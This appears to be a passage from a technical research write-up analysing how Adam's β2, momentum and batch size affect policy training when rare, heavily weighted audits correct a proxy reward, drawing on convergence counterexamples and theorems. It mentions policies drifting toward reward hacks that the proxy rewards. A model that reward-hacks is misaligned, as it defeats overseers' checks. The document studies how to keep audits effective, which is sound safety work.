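Skewness also matters for the theory. Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam by a stochastic differential equation, a continuous-time model of noisy training. Their proof limits the third moment of the noise to keep its skewness low, but they warn that the constant in this limit could be large in practice, and the equation would then miss the effects of higher moments. If every audit returns the same reward, the skewness of the batch gradient is about 1/√(q·B), or 0.4, 4 and 12.5 for the three settings in the first table. In their simulations on common vision and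 language tasks, the equation closely matched the test accuracy of real training, but those tasks had no rare audits with this much skew.

### Choosing β2 for a given audit rate

A trainer who knows λ and wants a particular N can set 1 − β2 = λ/N. For N = 45 with B = 64, the memory must be about 730 steps (β2 ≈ 0.9986) at a 0.1% audit rate and about 7,050 steps (β2 ≈ 0.99986) at a 0.01% rate. With β2 = 0.95, which is common in language-model training, N cannot exceed 20, because the memory is 20 steps and λ is at most 1. A trainer who uses that value needs several audits in the same batch.

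Research on ordinary language-model training also favors longer memories for small batches. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, recommend choosing β2 so that a squared gradient loses half its weight in v after a fixed number of training tokens, not a fixed number of steps. Changing the batch size from B to B* then changes β2 to

β2* = β2^(B*/B)

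A β2 of 0.95 at batch size 512 rescales to 0.9999 at batch size 1. Another researcher had found that, with β2 fixed at 0.95, batches of 16 and 32 performed worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated the experiments with the rescaled β2, the small batches did about as well as the large ones.

If output lengths stay about the same, this rule also keeps N roughly constant when the batch shrinks, because a fixed number of tokens contains a fixed number of outputs and therefore of audits. It does not show whether N was large enough to begin with. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports a similar pattern: values of β2 from 0.99 to 0.9995 substantially helped training with batches below 262,000 tokens, while 0.95 helped large batches in short runs. Every batch in both studies had a dense gradient, so they support raising β2 for smaller batches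 but not a specific value for rare audits. Formal results also support raising it, including a theorem that requires a larger β2 for smaller batches.

A long memory (β2 close to 1) gives little protection early in a run, because v reflects only the audits so far. At a 0.1% audit rate and B = 64, it takes about 730 steps to reach 45 audited steps, whatever the value of β2. As β2 approaches 1, the bias-corrected v̂ becomes a plain average of all squared gradients so far. Kingma and Ba note that the bias correction is essential here, since without it a β2 extremely close to 1 would produce enormous updates.

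The main drawback of a long memory is that old spikes keep slowing the routine steps. A long memory also makes v slow to adapt when gradients change size, for example when the model stops producing a failure that used to cause large corrections. Once N is large and the gradients are steady, lengthening the memory further helps little. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) similarly finds that β2 has minimal effect on which weights visibly change when gradient statistics are stationary.

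The same paper also describes how small steps can be lost to rounding. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, updates much smaller than about 1/256 of a weight tend to disappear. Adam's average step scales as √λ, so a lower audit rate makes this loss more likely when the trainer stores the weights only in BF16.

Another option is to increase β1, which averages more verdicts before the division. Zhou and colleagues study a fixed sequence of losses that repeats forever, with bounded gradients and effective step sizes. They prove that a large enough β1 then brings Adam's average error within a fixed limit for any β2, because m approaches the average gradient over a full cycle. For audits, m would have to cover many verdicts, but its usual memory of ten steps contains only 0.6 audited steps on average at λ = 6.2%. Lengthening m's memory is also risky unless v's memory grows with it. Ferbach and colleagues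 show that if m's memory keeps growing while β2 stays fixed, the denominator shrinks during a long gap but m does not, so the movement between audits grows without limit as audits become rarer. Growing both memories together reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so they add the √p factor.

### Larger batches and a fixed number of audits

Gradient accumulation sums the gradients from several batches before taking one optimizer step. Accumulating K batches makes the effective batch size K·B and raises N by up to a factor of K for the same β2. With B = 64, a 0.1% audit rate and β2 = 0.95, accumulating ten batches raises λ from 6.2% to 47% and N from 1.2 to 9.5. Increasing β2 to 0.995 instead would raise N to 12.4 without reducing the number of optimizer steps.

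Accumulation has an advantage over a higher β2 because it lets several audits share a step. In the +1 and −10 example with β2 = 0.95, two audits in every batch leave the average step close to zero, and three make it negative. At B = 512 and a 1% audit rate, each batch contains about five audits on average, which gives the average step the right sign even with β2 = 0.95.

The drawback of K-fold accumulation is that it takes K times fewer steps for the same number of outputs. Where Adam's step scales as √(q·B), each step is on average only √K times longer, so the total movement falls by a factor of √K unless the trainer raises the learning rate by √K. This agrees with the rule that Malladi and colleagues derive, which multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) reaches a consistent result through a different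 continuous-time derivation.

However, the rule also multiplies 1 − β2 by the increase in batch size, which keeps N about the same when audits are rare. A trainer who enlarges the batch to raise N should therefore leave β2 unchanged. The learning-rate part of the rule is also uncertain. For a 30-million-parameter language model, Marek and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 1 to 1,024 required a learning rate only about 3 times higher, not the 32 times that the square-root rule predicts. If audited training behaved the same way, accumulation on that scale would cut the movement per output to about a tenth.

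Studies disagree about how much increasing the batch size harms training in general. Marek and colleagues got their best results at the smallest batch sizes and advise against gradient accumulation unless training runs on several devices with separate copies of the model. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that for a fixed number of tokens, Adam performed better as batch size increased, up to a point. They kept β2 at 0.95 throughout, which may have put small batches at a disadvantage. A larger batch can also require a different β1. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) concludes from simplified models of SGD with momentum that a momentum setting tuned on small batches may work poorly on large ones.

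The trainer can select exactly n outputs at random from every batch of B outputs. Each output then has an audit probability of n/B, and multiplying an audited output's reward by B/n keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. If n is at least 1, every batch contains an audit, so λ is 1. However, this requires enough audits for every batch. One audit per batch of 64 is a rate of 1.6%, which takes about 16 times as many audits as a rate of 0.1%. To stay at 0.1%, the trainer would need a batch of 1,000 outputs for each audit.

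Fixing the number of audits per batch removes the noise that comes from some batches having more audits than others. If every audit returns the same reward and pushes the parameter equally, there is no other noise, so the batch gradient becomes constant. Fixing the number helps very little when the verdicts differ. In the +1 and −10 example, the variance of a single verdict is 10.89 and its second moment is 10.9, so nearly all the noise remains. With exactly one audit per batch and β2 = 0.95, N is 20 and the parameter still moves in the wrong direction. Raising β2 to 0.999 increases N to 1,000, which is enough for the parameter to move in the right direction.

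## Cases where Adam settles at the wrong point

A wrong average step does the most harm when it persists, because training then ends in the wrong place however long it runs. Kingma and Ba had offered a proof that this could not happen on convex problems, but Reddi and colleagues found the error in it. The proof assumes that the ratio √v/α never falls from one step to the next. This holds for SGD, where √v is constant and the learning rate α only shrinks. Under Adam, the ratio falls whenever √v shrinks faster than α, as it does after a gradient spike. Reddi and colleagues then built problems in which Adam ends at the worst available point.

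### One steep slope in three

The simplest problem in "On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" has a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss at each step is linear in x, with slope C > 2 on every third step and slope −1 on the other two. The slopes over three steps add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best fixed point is x = −1. The paper measures success by regret, the optimizer's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point. If an optimizer converges to the best point, its regret per step falls to zero.

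Reddi and colleagues set β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²), and let the learning rate shrink as 1/√t. This β2 makes β2·C² equal to 1 − β2, and the proof uses that equality to compare the moves in each direction:

1. On the steep step, v is at least (1 − β2)·C², so x moves down by at most α/√(1 − β2).
2. On each of the other two steps, v is at most β2·C² + (1 − β2), which equals 2(1 − β2). So x moves up by at least α/√(2(1 − β2)).
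3. Two such moves up come to at least √2 times the largest possible move down. The spare factor of √2 covers the small fall in the learning rate within the cycle.

The parameter therefore ends at x = +1, the worst point in the interval, and the regret grows by at least 2C − 4 every three steps. With C = 3, once v settles into a repeating pattern, x moves down by 1.05α and then up by 0.76α and 0.97α, a net 0.68α in the wrong direction. SGD would move it down by a net α.

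But for C = 3, β2 is 0.1, which gives v a memory of about one step, and nobody trains with such a value. A second theorem covers realistic settings. For any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, Adam fails on a problem where the slope is C once every C steps and −1 otherwise, provided that C is large enough. The slopes in each cycle of C steps add up to 1, so x = −1 is still the best point.

With β1 = 0.9, the proof requires C to be above about 3,200 for β2 = 0.99 and above about 42,600 for β2 = 0.999. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Adam can fail at much smaller values of C. In a simulation with β2 = 0.99 and slopes equivalent to C = 101, Adam failed by ending at x = +1. Increasing ε does not prevent failure in general, because for any ε, Adam still fails on a version of the problem with steeper slopes.

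### The same problem as an audit scheme

Reddi and colleagues also prove a random version. At each step the slope is C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise, so the average slope is δ, a positive number. This is the earlier mixed-scheme example, in which the proxy contributes −1 at every step, but with an audit correction worth 1 + δ instead of 2. If a fraction λ of steps has an audit and the trainer multiplies the correction by 1/λ, the gradient at an audited step is

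−1 + (1 + δ)/λ

which equals C when λ = (1 + δ)/(C + 1). A larger C therefore means rarer audits. In these terms, the theorem states that for any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, and any δ, sufficiently rare audits turn Adam's average step in the wrong direction.

The proof compares how fast the audits' and the proxy's contributions shrink as C grows. An audit's spike moves the parameter by a bounded distance and arrives about once in C steps, so the audits contribute roughly 1/C per step. (Momentum adds a factor of log C, which doesn't change the outcome.) The average of v is about (1 + δ)·C, so the proxy's steps shrink only as 1/√C. When C is large enough, the proxy's steps add up to more than the audits'.

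How rare is too rare depends on how nearly the proxy and the correction cancel. The expansion used earlier for the +1 and −10 rewards puts the change of direction, when δ is small, at about

N = (1 + δ)/(2δ)

where N is again the average number of audited steps within v's memory. If the true gradient is a tenth the size of the proxy's opposing push, N must be above about 5.5. If it is 2% of that push, N must be above about 25.

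Reddi and colleagues simulated a case of the second kind, with a slope of 1,010 at 1% of steps and −10 at the rest, so the average slope was +0.2. They used β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, which made N equal to 1, and Adam went to the wrong point, x = +1. By the formula above, the average step would have been correct only with β2 above about 0.9996, or a memory of about 2,500 steps. They proposed AMSGrad, a variant whose denominator never decreases, and it reached the right point in the same test.

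### Failure at every fixed β1 and β2

These results required β1 < √β2, and the slopes in their examples grew without limit as β1 or β2 approached 1, so it was possible that Adam failed only on problems with extreme gradients. Heilman and Mohanty removed both limitations in July 2026. For every fixed β1 and β2 below 1 and every ε, they give a problem with slopes no steeper than 3 on which Adam ends at the worst point. It is the three-step problem again, with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number that depends on β1, β2 and ε. The result requires the learning rate to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the steps could still cover any distance.

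The argument starts at δ = 0, where the average gradient is exactly zero. The slopes don't depend on x, so m and v settle into a repeating three-step cycle. In each cycle, m is positive once and negative twice, and its three values add up to zero. But v is largest on the step where m is positive, so Adam divides the positive value by the largest of the three denominators. The steps therefore don't cancel, and x drifts upward. The drift changes continuously with the steep slope, so it is still upward when that slope is slightly above 2, where x should move down.

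With β1 = 0, β2 = 0.95 and slopes of 2, −1 and −1, v cycles through 2.05, 2.00 and 1.95. The parameter moves down by 1.396α and then up by 0.707α and 0.716α, a net rise of 0.027α every three steps. This drift disappears when the steep slope reaches about 2.04, and above that Adam moves the right way, so it fails on this problem only when the steep slope is between 2 and 2.04. In that range, the average slope is at most 0.013, while a typical gradient is about 1.4. With a steep slope of 2.02 and a constant learning rate of 0.001, x would need around 450,000 steps to travel from the best point to the worst.

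Heilman and Mohanty prove the same result for random order, where the steep slope appears at each step with probability 1/3. Their proof relies on the negative covariance between m and 1/√v, which alone determines the average step when the average gradient is zero.

The table compares the two orders for several settings, with ε left out. The figures for random order are approximate and come from expanding the denominator around its average.

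| β1 and β2 | Wrong-way movement per three steps at slope 2, fixed order | The same, random order | Slope above which Adam moves the right way, fixed order | The same, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.95 | 0.027α | 0.053α | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.0019α | 0.037α | 2.003 | 2.05 |
| 0 and 0.999 | 0.0005α | 0.0011α | 2.0008 | 2.0015 |
| 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.00004α | 0.0011α | 2.00005 | 2.0015 |

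Random order is the relevant case for audits, and the errors there are larger. In the fixed order, v is at its lowest just before each steep slope, which partly offsets the damping. Random order removes that advantage and doubles the drift when β1 is 0. Momentum also helps much less in random order. With β2 = 0.95, raising β1 to 0.9 cuts the drift 14-fold when the slopes arrive in a regular cycle, because m then averages over about three whole cycles. In random order it cuts the drift by only 30%, and with β2 = 0.999 it makes almost no difference.

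A larger ε narrows the range in which Adam fails but does not eliminate it. For β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.95 in the fixed order, an ε of 10, about seven times the typical gradient, lowers the upper end of the range from 2.04 to about 2.005.

The theorem extends to several other optimizers, including AdamW and Muon, which normalizes whole weight matrices. The AdamW version is less informative than the others because it keeps the parameter between −4 and −2, where weight decay also pulls it in the wrong direction. With a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a small δ, SGD with the same decay would end at the same wrong point.

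### Curved losses and the Adam vector field

On a straight-line loss, the true gradient is the same everywhere, so whether Adam moves in the right direction on average doesn't depend on the parameter's value. On a curved loss, the true gradient shrinks to zero as the parameter nears the minimum. Close enough to the minimum, any error in Adam's average step, however small, outweighs the true gradient, and Adam settles where the two balance.

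Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, locate this resting point with what they call the Adam vector field. To find its value at a parameter setting θ, hold θ fixed, let Adam process an endless stream of fresh data, and take the average of its normalized step:

f(θ) = −E[m/(√v + ε)]

Here m and v are the running averages that Adam would have after infinitely many steps at that θ. When the learning rate is very small, θ hardly changes over the recent steps that dominate m and v, so f describes the direction in which Adam moves. The paper builds on an earlier theorem, which states that if Adam converges, f must be zero at its limit. SGD's limit is instead a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero. The two conditions can hold at different points.

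Suppose the data X equals 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (θ − X)². The same problem arises when a trainer estimates an average reward from audits, if every true reward is 1, the audit rate is 10%, and the trainer scales each audited reward up to 10. The gradient, 2(θ − X), averages to zero at the mean, θ = 1, so SGD settles there. Memoryless Adam takes steps of equal length toward whichever value comes up. Nine steps in ten go toward 0, so it settles at 0, the median.

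Adam with a longer memory lands between the two. With β1 = 0, β2 = 0.95 and one data point per step, f is zero at about θ = 0.79, so the estimate is a fifth too low. With β2 = 0.999 it is about 0.996. For batches of M data points, the same expansion as before gives the distance from the mean as roughly

(1 − β2)/(2M) · (third central moment)/(variance)

For these data, the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) is 72 and the variance is 9, so Adam settles 4(1 − β2)/M below the mean, where M is the batch size. With a batch of 32 and β2 = 0.95, that distance would be only about 0.006.

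The error is zero when the data are symmetric, meaning they are as likely to fall any given distance above their mean as below it. At the mean, every sequence of gradients is then as likely as the same sequence with all its signs reversed. Reversing the signs reverses the sign of m and leaves v unchanged, so the steps cancel on average and f is zero.

The symmetry theorem covers squared loss and data that take at most two values. If ε is above zero, β1² < β2 and the learning rate falls to zero at a suitable pace, Adam converges to the minimizer at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric. For two different values, that means each has probability one half. SGD does not need the data to be symmetric. Audited rewards are usually 0 and occasionally very large, so they are about as far from symmetric as two-valued data can be.

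### How large the error is

Dereich and colleagues also bound the error on a much wider class of problems, those with bounded data and a strongly convex expected objective, which curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. They assume that Adam's parameters stay bounded. At step n, with learning rate α_n, the typical distance from the minimizer is then at most

c · (1 − β2)/M + c′ · √α_n

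when the batch size M is above some threshold. Below the threshold, the first term is c/M, with no help from β2. The constant c does not depend on β2, M or n, while c′ can depend on β1 and β2. SGD has a bound with only the second term, which disappears as the learning rate falls. Simulations in the paper suggest that the first term shrinks no faster than the bound indicates, and the estimate of 4(1 − β2)/M above has the same form.

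The paper concludes that the extra term is often too small to notice. For M = 32 and β2 = 0.95, (1 − β2)/M is 1/640, which is smaller than √α when the learning rate α is above about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Many language-model runs stay above that rate for most or all of their steps.

This comparison leaves out the constants, and rare audits make c large. Suppose the data equal 1/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the mean stays at 1 as the audit rate falls. The distance from the mean is then about

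(1 − β2)/(2qM)

which is close to 1/(2N) when audits are rare. At an audit rate of 1%, with the same batch of 32 and β2 = 0.95, Adam would settle about 8% below the mean, roughly 50 times the 1/640 in the paper's comparison. The random wandering around that resting point has a standard deviation of about √α, or 0.03 at a learning rate of 0.001. In this example, the systematic error is larger than the noise at any learning rate commonly used for language models.

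### Choosing β2 after the problem is known

Both sets of counterexamples fix β1 and β2 first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those values. In practice, someone training a model starts with the problem and then chooses β2. Heilman and Mohanty acknowledge this objection and contrast their theorem with work by Yushun Zhang and co-authors, who fix the functions first and show that Adam then converges for some choice of β1 and β2. The table above is consistent with this result. If the steep slope is 2.01 and the order is random, any β2 above about 0.993 gives the right direction.

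Reddi and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argued that problem-dependent settings may have to differ from one parameter to the next, and that tuning them all would defeat the purpose of an adaptive method. This objection seems too strong for β2. Raising β2 reduces the error for every parameter, so a single value high enough for the worst parameter also works for the others, although v then takes longer to recover after each spike.

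The symmetry theorem shows that, in general, no fixed β2 below 1 makes Adam settle exactly at the minimizer of a curved loss with asymmetric data. A β2 closer to 1 moves the resting point closer to the minimizer, so a trainer can choose β2 to keep the error within a given tolerance. Removing the error completely would require a β2 that rises toward 1 during training, or batches that keep growing.

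With audits, it is also hard to choose β2 in practice, because the value a trainer needs depends on how nearly the proxy and the correction cancel and on how severe the rarest failures are. Trainers run audits to learn these two things, and early in a run they have few audits to estimate them from.

### From these problems to policy gradients

Part of this theory applies directly to reinforcement learning, because Adam updates each parameter from that parameter's own sequence of gradients, whether they come from a loss function or a policy-gradient estimator. As long as the policy changes little over v's averaging window, the Adam vector field gives the average step. If that field points away from the true policy gradient at the current policy, training moves the wrong way from there. The example with data of 10 and 0 also applies to a component of some real training set-ups. A trainer who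 uses Adam to fit a constant baseline (an estimate of the average reward) to scaled audit rewards by squared error would get an estimate that is too low.

The straight-line problems are only an analogy for where Adam ends up when training a policy. In those problems the slopes never depend on x, so Adam keeps drifting until it reaches the worst point. A policy, however, generates its own training data, so if Adam drifts toward a hack that the proxy rewards, hacked outputs become more common and audits catch them more often. N then rises, and the average step may reverse direction before every output is a hack. But this correction is limited, because with 64 outputs per batch, an audit rate of 0.1% and β2 = 0.95, N cannot exceed 1.2 even when every output is a hack.

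The same feedback could also stop Adam from making progress while some hacks remain, because N falls as training removes hacks. The Countdown-Code runs of Li and colleagues were probably far from that point, since N would still have been about 170 at the end with the illustrative batch size of 64. In a run with a 1% audit rate and β2 = 0.95, N would be about 0.1 at a hack rate of 1%.

The theorems also describe what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity and the learning rate falls to zero, on convex problems that mostly have one parameter. Dereich and colleagues note that the objectives in neural-network training are almost never convex. A reinforcement learning run often stops long before any parameter would settle, so the direction and speed of the average step matter more than where Adam would end up. A drift as slow as the one in the Heilman and Mohanty example would have no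 visible effect in such a run, but a policy trained with rare audits and a proxy that nearly cancels them could go wrong early.

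## Conditions under which Adam reaches a stationary point

Convergence theorems for Adam avoid the counterexamples by assuming either that β2 is chosen after the problem is fixed or that it rises toward 1. Most cover non-convex objectives, so they guarantee only that Adam approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best parameter setting.

### The alignment condition

Let f be the expected objective written as a loss, ∇f its gradient, and u the normalized step, so that Adam moves the parameters from θ to θ − α·u. Suppose f is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then

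f(θ − α·u) ≤ f(θ) − α·⟨∇f, u⟩ + (L/2)·α²·‖u‖²

The inner product ⟨∇f, u⟩ multiplies each parameter's true gradient by its step and sums the products. When α is small, the last term matters little, so the loss falls on average as long as E⟨∇f, u⟩ is positive. SGD always meets this condition because its expected inner product is ‖∇f‖², but for Adam the condition must be proved.

One parameter with β1 = 0 and no ε is enough to show how β2 helps. Let μ be the true gradient, taken as positive, and let w be β2·v just before the new gradient g arrives. The step is

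u = g/√(w + (1 − β2)·g²)

Because w does not depend on g, dividing by √w alone would give an average step of μ/√w, which has the right sign. Adding (1 − β2)·g² to the denominator changes the step by at most about 0.3·√(1 − β2)·g²/w, whatever the value of g. Therefore

E[u] ≥ μ/√w − 0.3·√(1 − β2)·E[g²]/w

As β2 approaches 1, the second term vanishes, because a single gradient has almost no effect on the denominator that divides it. Dereich and colleagues review an older bound on Adam's gradient norm that contains the same factor √(1 − β2). If the third moment of g is also finite, the second term can be replaced by (1 − β2)·E[|g|³]/(2w^1.5), which shrinks faster as β2 rises.

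In the pure scheme with rare audits and v near its average, the first version of the inequality guarantees the right direction when

N > 0.09·E[r²·s²]/μ²

where N is the average number of audited steps within v's memory. In the earlier example with nine rewards of +1 for every −10, this requires N above about 98. The third-moment version requires about 46, and the direct expansion put the change of sign at about 45. So the step at the heart of these proofs is reasonably tight for audits, even though the finished theorems are not.

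The required N grows without limit as μ approaches zero, so a fixed β2 is not enough here either. With β2 fixed, the proof applies only while the true gradient is above about 0.3·√((1 − β2)·E[g²]).

Momentum complicates the argument because m also contains older gradients, on which w already depends. Some proofs let β1 decay to zero, while others avoid comparing each step with its own gradient.

### Theorems for finite variance

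*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) reports that Yushun Zhang and co-authors (2022) showed that Adam converges in long enough runs as β2 approaches 1. Under the condition above, the largest safe value of 1 − β2 for audits is proportional to the audit rate, so a trainer who halves the audit rate should also halve 1 − β2.

Several later theorems tie β2 to the length of the run instead. Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, compare them. In *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2022), Défossez and co-authors assume a smooth objective and a cap on every sampled gradient. For a run of K steps they set

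α = 1/√K and β2 = 1 − 1/K

and the expected squared gradient norm then falls as log K/√K. The inequality above shows why 1/K is a natural choice. It makes √(1 − β2) equal to 1/√K, so the alignment error shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the bound.

Under this schedule, v's memory is as long as the run, so N is the expected number of audited steps in the run. With 64 outputs per batch and an audit rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps has 64 audits on average, but a few share a step, so N is 62. At an audit rate of 0.01%, N is only 6.4, which is too low for the +1 and −10 example. A run can follow the schedule exactly and still move the parameters in the wrong direction, because the theorem only describes what happens as K grows.

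Wang and co-authors (2023) also use β2 = 1 − 1/K, but they assume only a finite variance, not a cap on the gradients. Oowada and Iiduka list Wang's rate as log K/K^(1/4) for the squared gradient norm. The title of Wang's paper, *Closing the Gap Between the Upper Bound and Lower Bound of Adam's Iteration Complexity*, suggests that this is instead the rate for the norm itself, which would match the rate of Défossez and co-authors.

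Jin and co-authors (2025) use a weaker assumption that fits the mixed scheme particularly well. They let the second moment of the gradients grow with the size of the true gradient and with the gap between the current loss and the best possible loss. If the proxy and the audit disagree only on hacks, the frequency of large corrections is proportional to the hack rate. The loss gap also grows with the hack rate, so the noise from the corrections is at most a multiple of the gap, and that multiple grows as 1/q. With β1 fixed, α set to 1/√k and β2 set to 1 − 1/k at step k, they obtain a convergence rate of log²K/√K after K steps.

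All of these theorems require gradient estimates that are correct on average at the current parameters. Audited policy gradients meet this requirement if the trainer samples new outputs from the current policy at every step. Reusing a batch for several steps violates this requirement unless the trainer corrects for the change in the policy.

### How the constants grow as audits become rarer

At any fixed audit rate q, bounded audited rewards satisfy the finite-variance and capped-gradient assumptions, but the constants in these assumptions grow as q falls. With one output per batch, cutting q from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the gradient cap by 100 and the typical size of the noise by only about ten.

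Oowada and Iiduka give explicit constants for smooth objectives with a cap G_max on the sampled gradients. Their bound on the squared gradient norm has four terms. When ε is small compared with G_max, the constants grow as follows:

| Source of the term | Growth with the cap | Effect of a 100-fold higher cap |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting loss to the lowest loss | G_max | 10² |
| Momentum | G_max⁴ | 10⁸ |
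| β2 below 1 | G_max⁶ | 10¹² |
| Curvature of the loss | G_max³ | 10⁶ |

Even the slowest-growing constant in the bound greatly increases the number of steps required. The learning rate falls as 1/√k, so the bound falls as 1/√K apart from a logarithm, and a constant 100 times larger requires about 10,000 times as many steps. The other constants also contain negative powers of ε, up to ε⁻⁴ in the β2 term, and with ε = 10⁻⁸ that factor alone is 10³². The theorem establishes that Adam eventually converges at any positive audit rate, but it can't be used to predict how long that will take.

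In another theorem by Oowada and Iiduka, β2 can stay fixed instead of rising if the batch size increases fast enough, for example by a constant factor every few hundred steps, while β1 falls to zero. At a fixed audit rate, the number of audits per step grows by the same factor. The theorem also requires a learning rate below roughly ε²/(2L·G_max). When ε = 10⁻⁸ and L and G_max are both 1, this limit is under 10⁻¹⁶, which is lower than any trainer would use.

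### Weight decay moves the stationary point

For AdamW, Huan Li, Yiming Dong and Zhouchen Lin (2025) proved that the gradient's average ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its components, falls as K^(−1/4). But weight decay with a fixed coefficient makes it impossible to reach a stationary point of the original objective, except where the weights are zero. AdamW comes to rest where the average normalized step balances the decay. When N is large, the average normalized step is about μ/√E[g²], so at that point

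|μ| ≈ κ·|θ|·√E[g²]

where κ is the decay coefficient. With SGD and the same separate weight decay, the leftover gradient would be κ·|θ|, regardless of the audit rate. With AdamW it grows as 1/√q when audits are rare, because the spikes enlarge the denominator and weaken the gradient's push but not the decay. Cutting the audit rate by a factor of 100 therefore makes the leftover gradient ten times larger. Raising β2 doesn't remove this error. The trainer has to reduce κ.

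### When the heavy-tailed theorems apply

Audits at a fixed rate satisfy the heavy-tailed assumption for every p between 1 and 2, so a trainer can use the p that gives the best bound.

Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, bounds the average denominator in a way that shows what is at stake in this choice. If Γ is a cap on the true gradient and σ is the noise scale, then

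E[√v] ≤ Γ + σ·(2/p)^(1/p)·(memory length)^(1/p − 1/2)

At p = 2, the last factor is 1. At p = 1.5, it is 1.6 for β2 = 0.95 and 3.2 for β2 = 0.999. A larger β2 means a longer memory, which includes more of the extreme gradients and can increase the typical denominator.

With one output per batch, σ grows as q^(−(p−1)/p), so audits have a lower noise scale at p = 1.5 than at p = 2. This advantage outweighs the memory factor only if N, which is q times the memory length, is below about 1. The alignment condition requires a much larger N. Once β2 is high enough to meet that condition, the finite-variance bound is tighter, so heavy-tailed theory adds little for audits unless q falls toward zero during training.

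### Adam with randomly scaled steps

Liu and Pang both prove convergence for objectives that need not be smooth, such as those of networks with ReLU activations. The true gradient may change abruptly, but its size must stay below a cap. Ordinary stationarity is too strict for such functions. For example, |x| has its minimum at 0, but its slope is −1 on one side and +1 on the other and never approaches zero. Both papers instead use a weaker condition, which requires the gradients at points around the solution to average to almost zero, with a penalty for how far those points are spread.

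The proofs avoid the alignment problem in three stages:

1. They multiply each Adam step by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average change in the loss then equals the average inner product between the unscaled step and the true gradient at the point where the step lands. No smoothness is needed for this.
2. The optimizer chooses its step before it samples the gradient at the landing point. The noise in that gradient is therefore independent of the step's denominator.
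3. The proofs compare Adam's recent steps with a fixed step straight down the average gradient of the same period. If Adam does nearly as well as that fixed step, the loss must keep falling until the average gradient is small.

Liu covers the usual form of Adam, with a separate denominator for each parameter and the bias correction. The best rate in the paper comes from setting β1 equal to β2. At p = 2, a schedule that achieves it for K steps is

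β1 = β2 = 1 − 1/(K + 1)^(8/13)

and the stationarity measure falls as K^(−2/13). A run of 1,000 steps would have a memory of about 70 steps in both averages, and a run of a million steps about 4,900. Both are far longer than m's usual memory of about 10 steps, so old audit verdicts would keep moving the parameters for longer.

The rate is slow. Halving the bound takes about 90 times as many steps at p = 2, and more than 90,000 times as many at p = 1.5. The theorem needs p above 4/3, and Liu's bound for a fixed β = β1 = β2 shows where this limit comes from. However long the run, an error of up to about

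[(1 − β)^(1/4)·Γ + (1 − β)^(3/4 − 1/p)·σ]/β^(1/4)

can remain, leaving out a constant factor. Raising β reduces the noise term only if 3/4 − 1/p is positive, which requires p > 4/3.

For audits, this bound is very loose. With p = 2, an audit rate of 1%, one output per step, Γ = 1, σ = 10 and β = 0.999, it allows a remaining error of about 2. The true gradient never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative here. Reducing the error to 0.1 would require a memory of about 150 million steps. The example of fitting a mean to audited rewards gave a much better estimate for the same set-up, in which Adam with β2 = 0.999 would settle only about 5% below the mean.

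### A shared denominator, and the price of rarer audits

Pang studies a version of Adam that divides every parameter's first moment by the same denominator, a running average of the whole gradient's squared length. A spike in one parameter's gradient therefore shortens the next steps for all parameters. Pang's theorem requires β1 ≤ β2, which limits the length of every step to α·√((1 − β1)/(1 − β2)), or 10α with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. Both decay rates must approach 1 as the target accuracy becomes stricter.

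Let η be the target accuracy. At p = 2, the number of steps needed grows as

(Γ + σ)⁵·η^(−13/2)

The exponent 13/2 matches Liu's rate. The best possible exponent in this setting is 7/2, and Pang reaches it by capping the length of each finished step at a value that depends on the target. The audited reward still enters m and v at full size, which it would not if the reward or the gradient were clipped. With the cap, the number of steps grows as (Γ + σ)²·η^(−7/2). The result holds for every p above 1, with a larger exponent when p is below 2.

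The power of σ in the bound determines how quickly the required number of steps grows as audits become rarer. At low audit rates σ grows as 1/√q, so without the limit on step length, the required number of steps grows as q^(−5/2). Cutting the audit rate by a factor of 100 would require 100,000 times as many steps and, since each step has 100 times fewer audits, 1,000 times as many audits in total. With the limit, the number of steps grows only as 1/q, and the total number of audits stays the same. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ordinary Adam needs more audits, but they do show that limiting step length removes the increase in total audits from the guarantee.

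A smaller p worsens the bound for unlimited steps. At p = 1.5, the required number of steps grows as q^(−5), so the same 100-fold cut in the audit rate would multiply that number by 10¹⁰.

### Adam with a vanishing β1

Oowada and Iiduka use ordinary learning rates with no random scaling. Their objective must be Hölder smooth, which means that for some h between 0 and 1,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖^h

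Ordinary smoothness is the case h = 1. A smaller h allows the gradient to change more sharply over short distances. The theorem also requires 1 + h ≤ p, along with a cap on the true gradient. In its best version, the learning rate at step k is proportional to k^(−1/(1+h)), β1 falls to zero, and 1 − β2 shrinks faster than k^(−2/(1+h)). The smallest expected squared gradient norm up to step K then falls as

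(log K/K^(h/(1+h)))^(p/(1+p))

With finite variance and ordinary smoothness, this is roughly K^(−1/3). With p = 1.5 and h = 0.5, it is roughly K^(−1/5).

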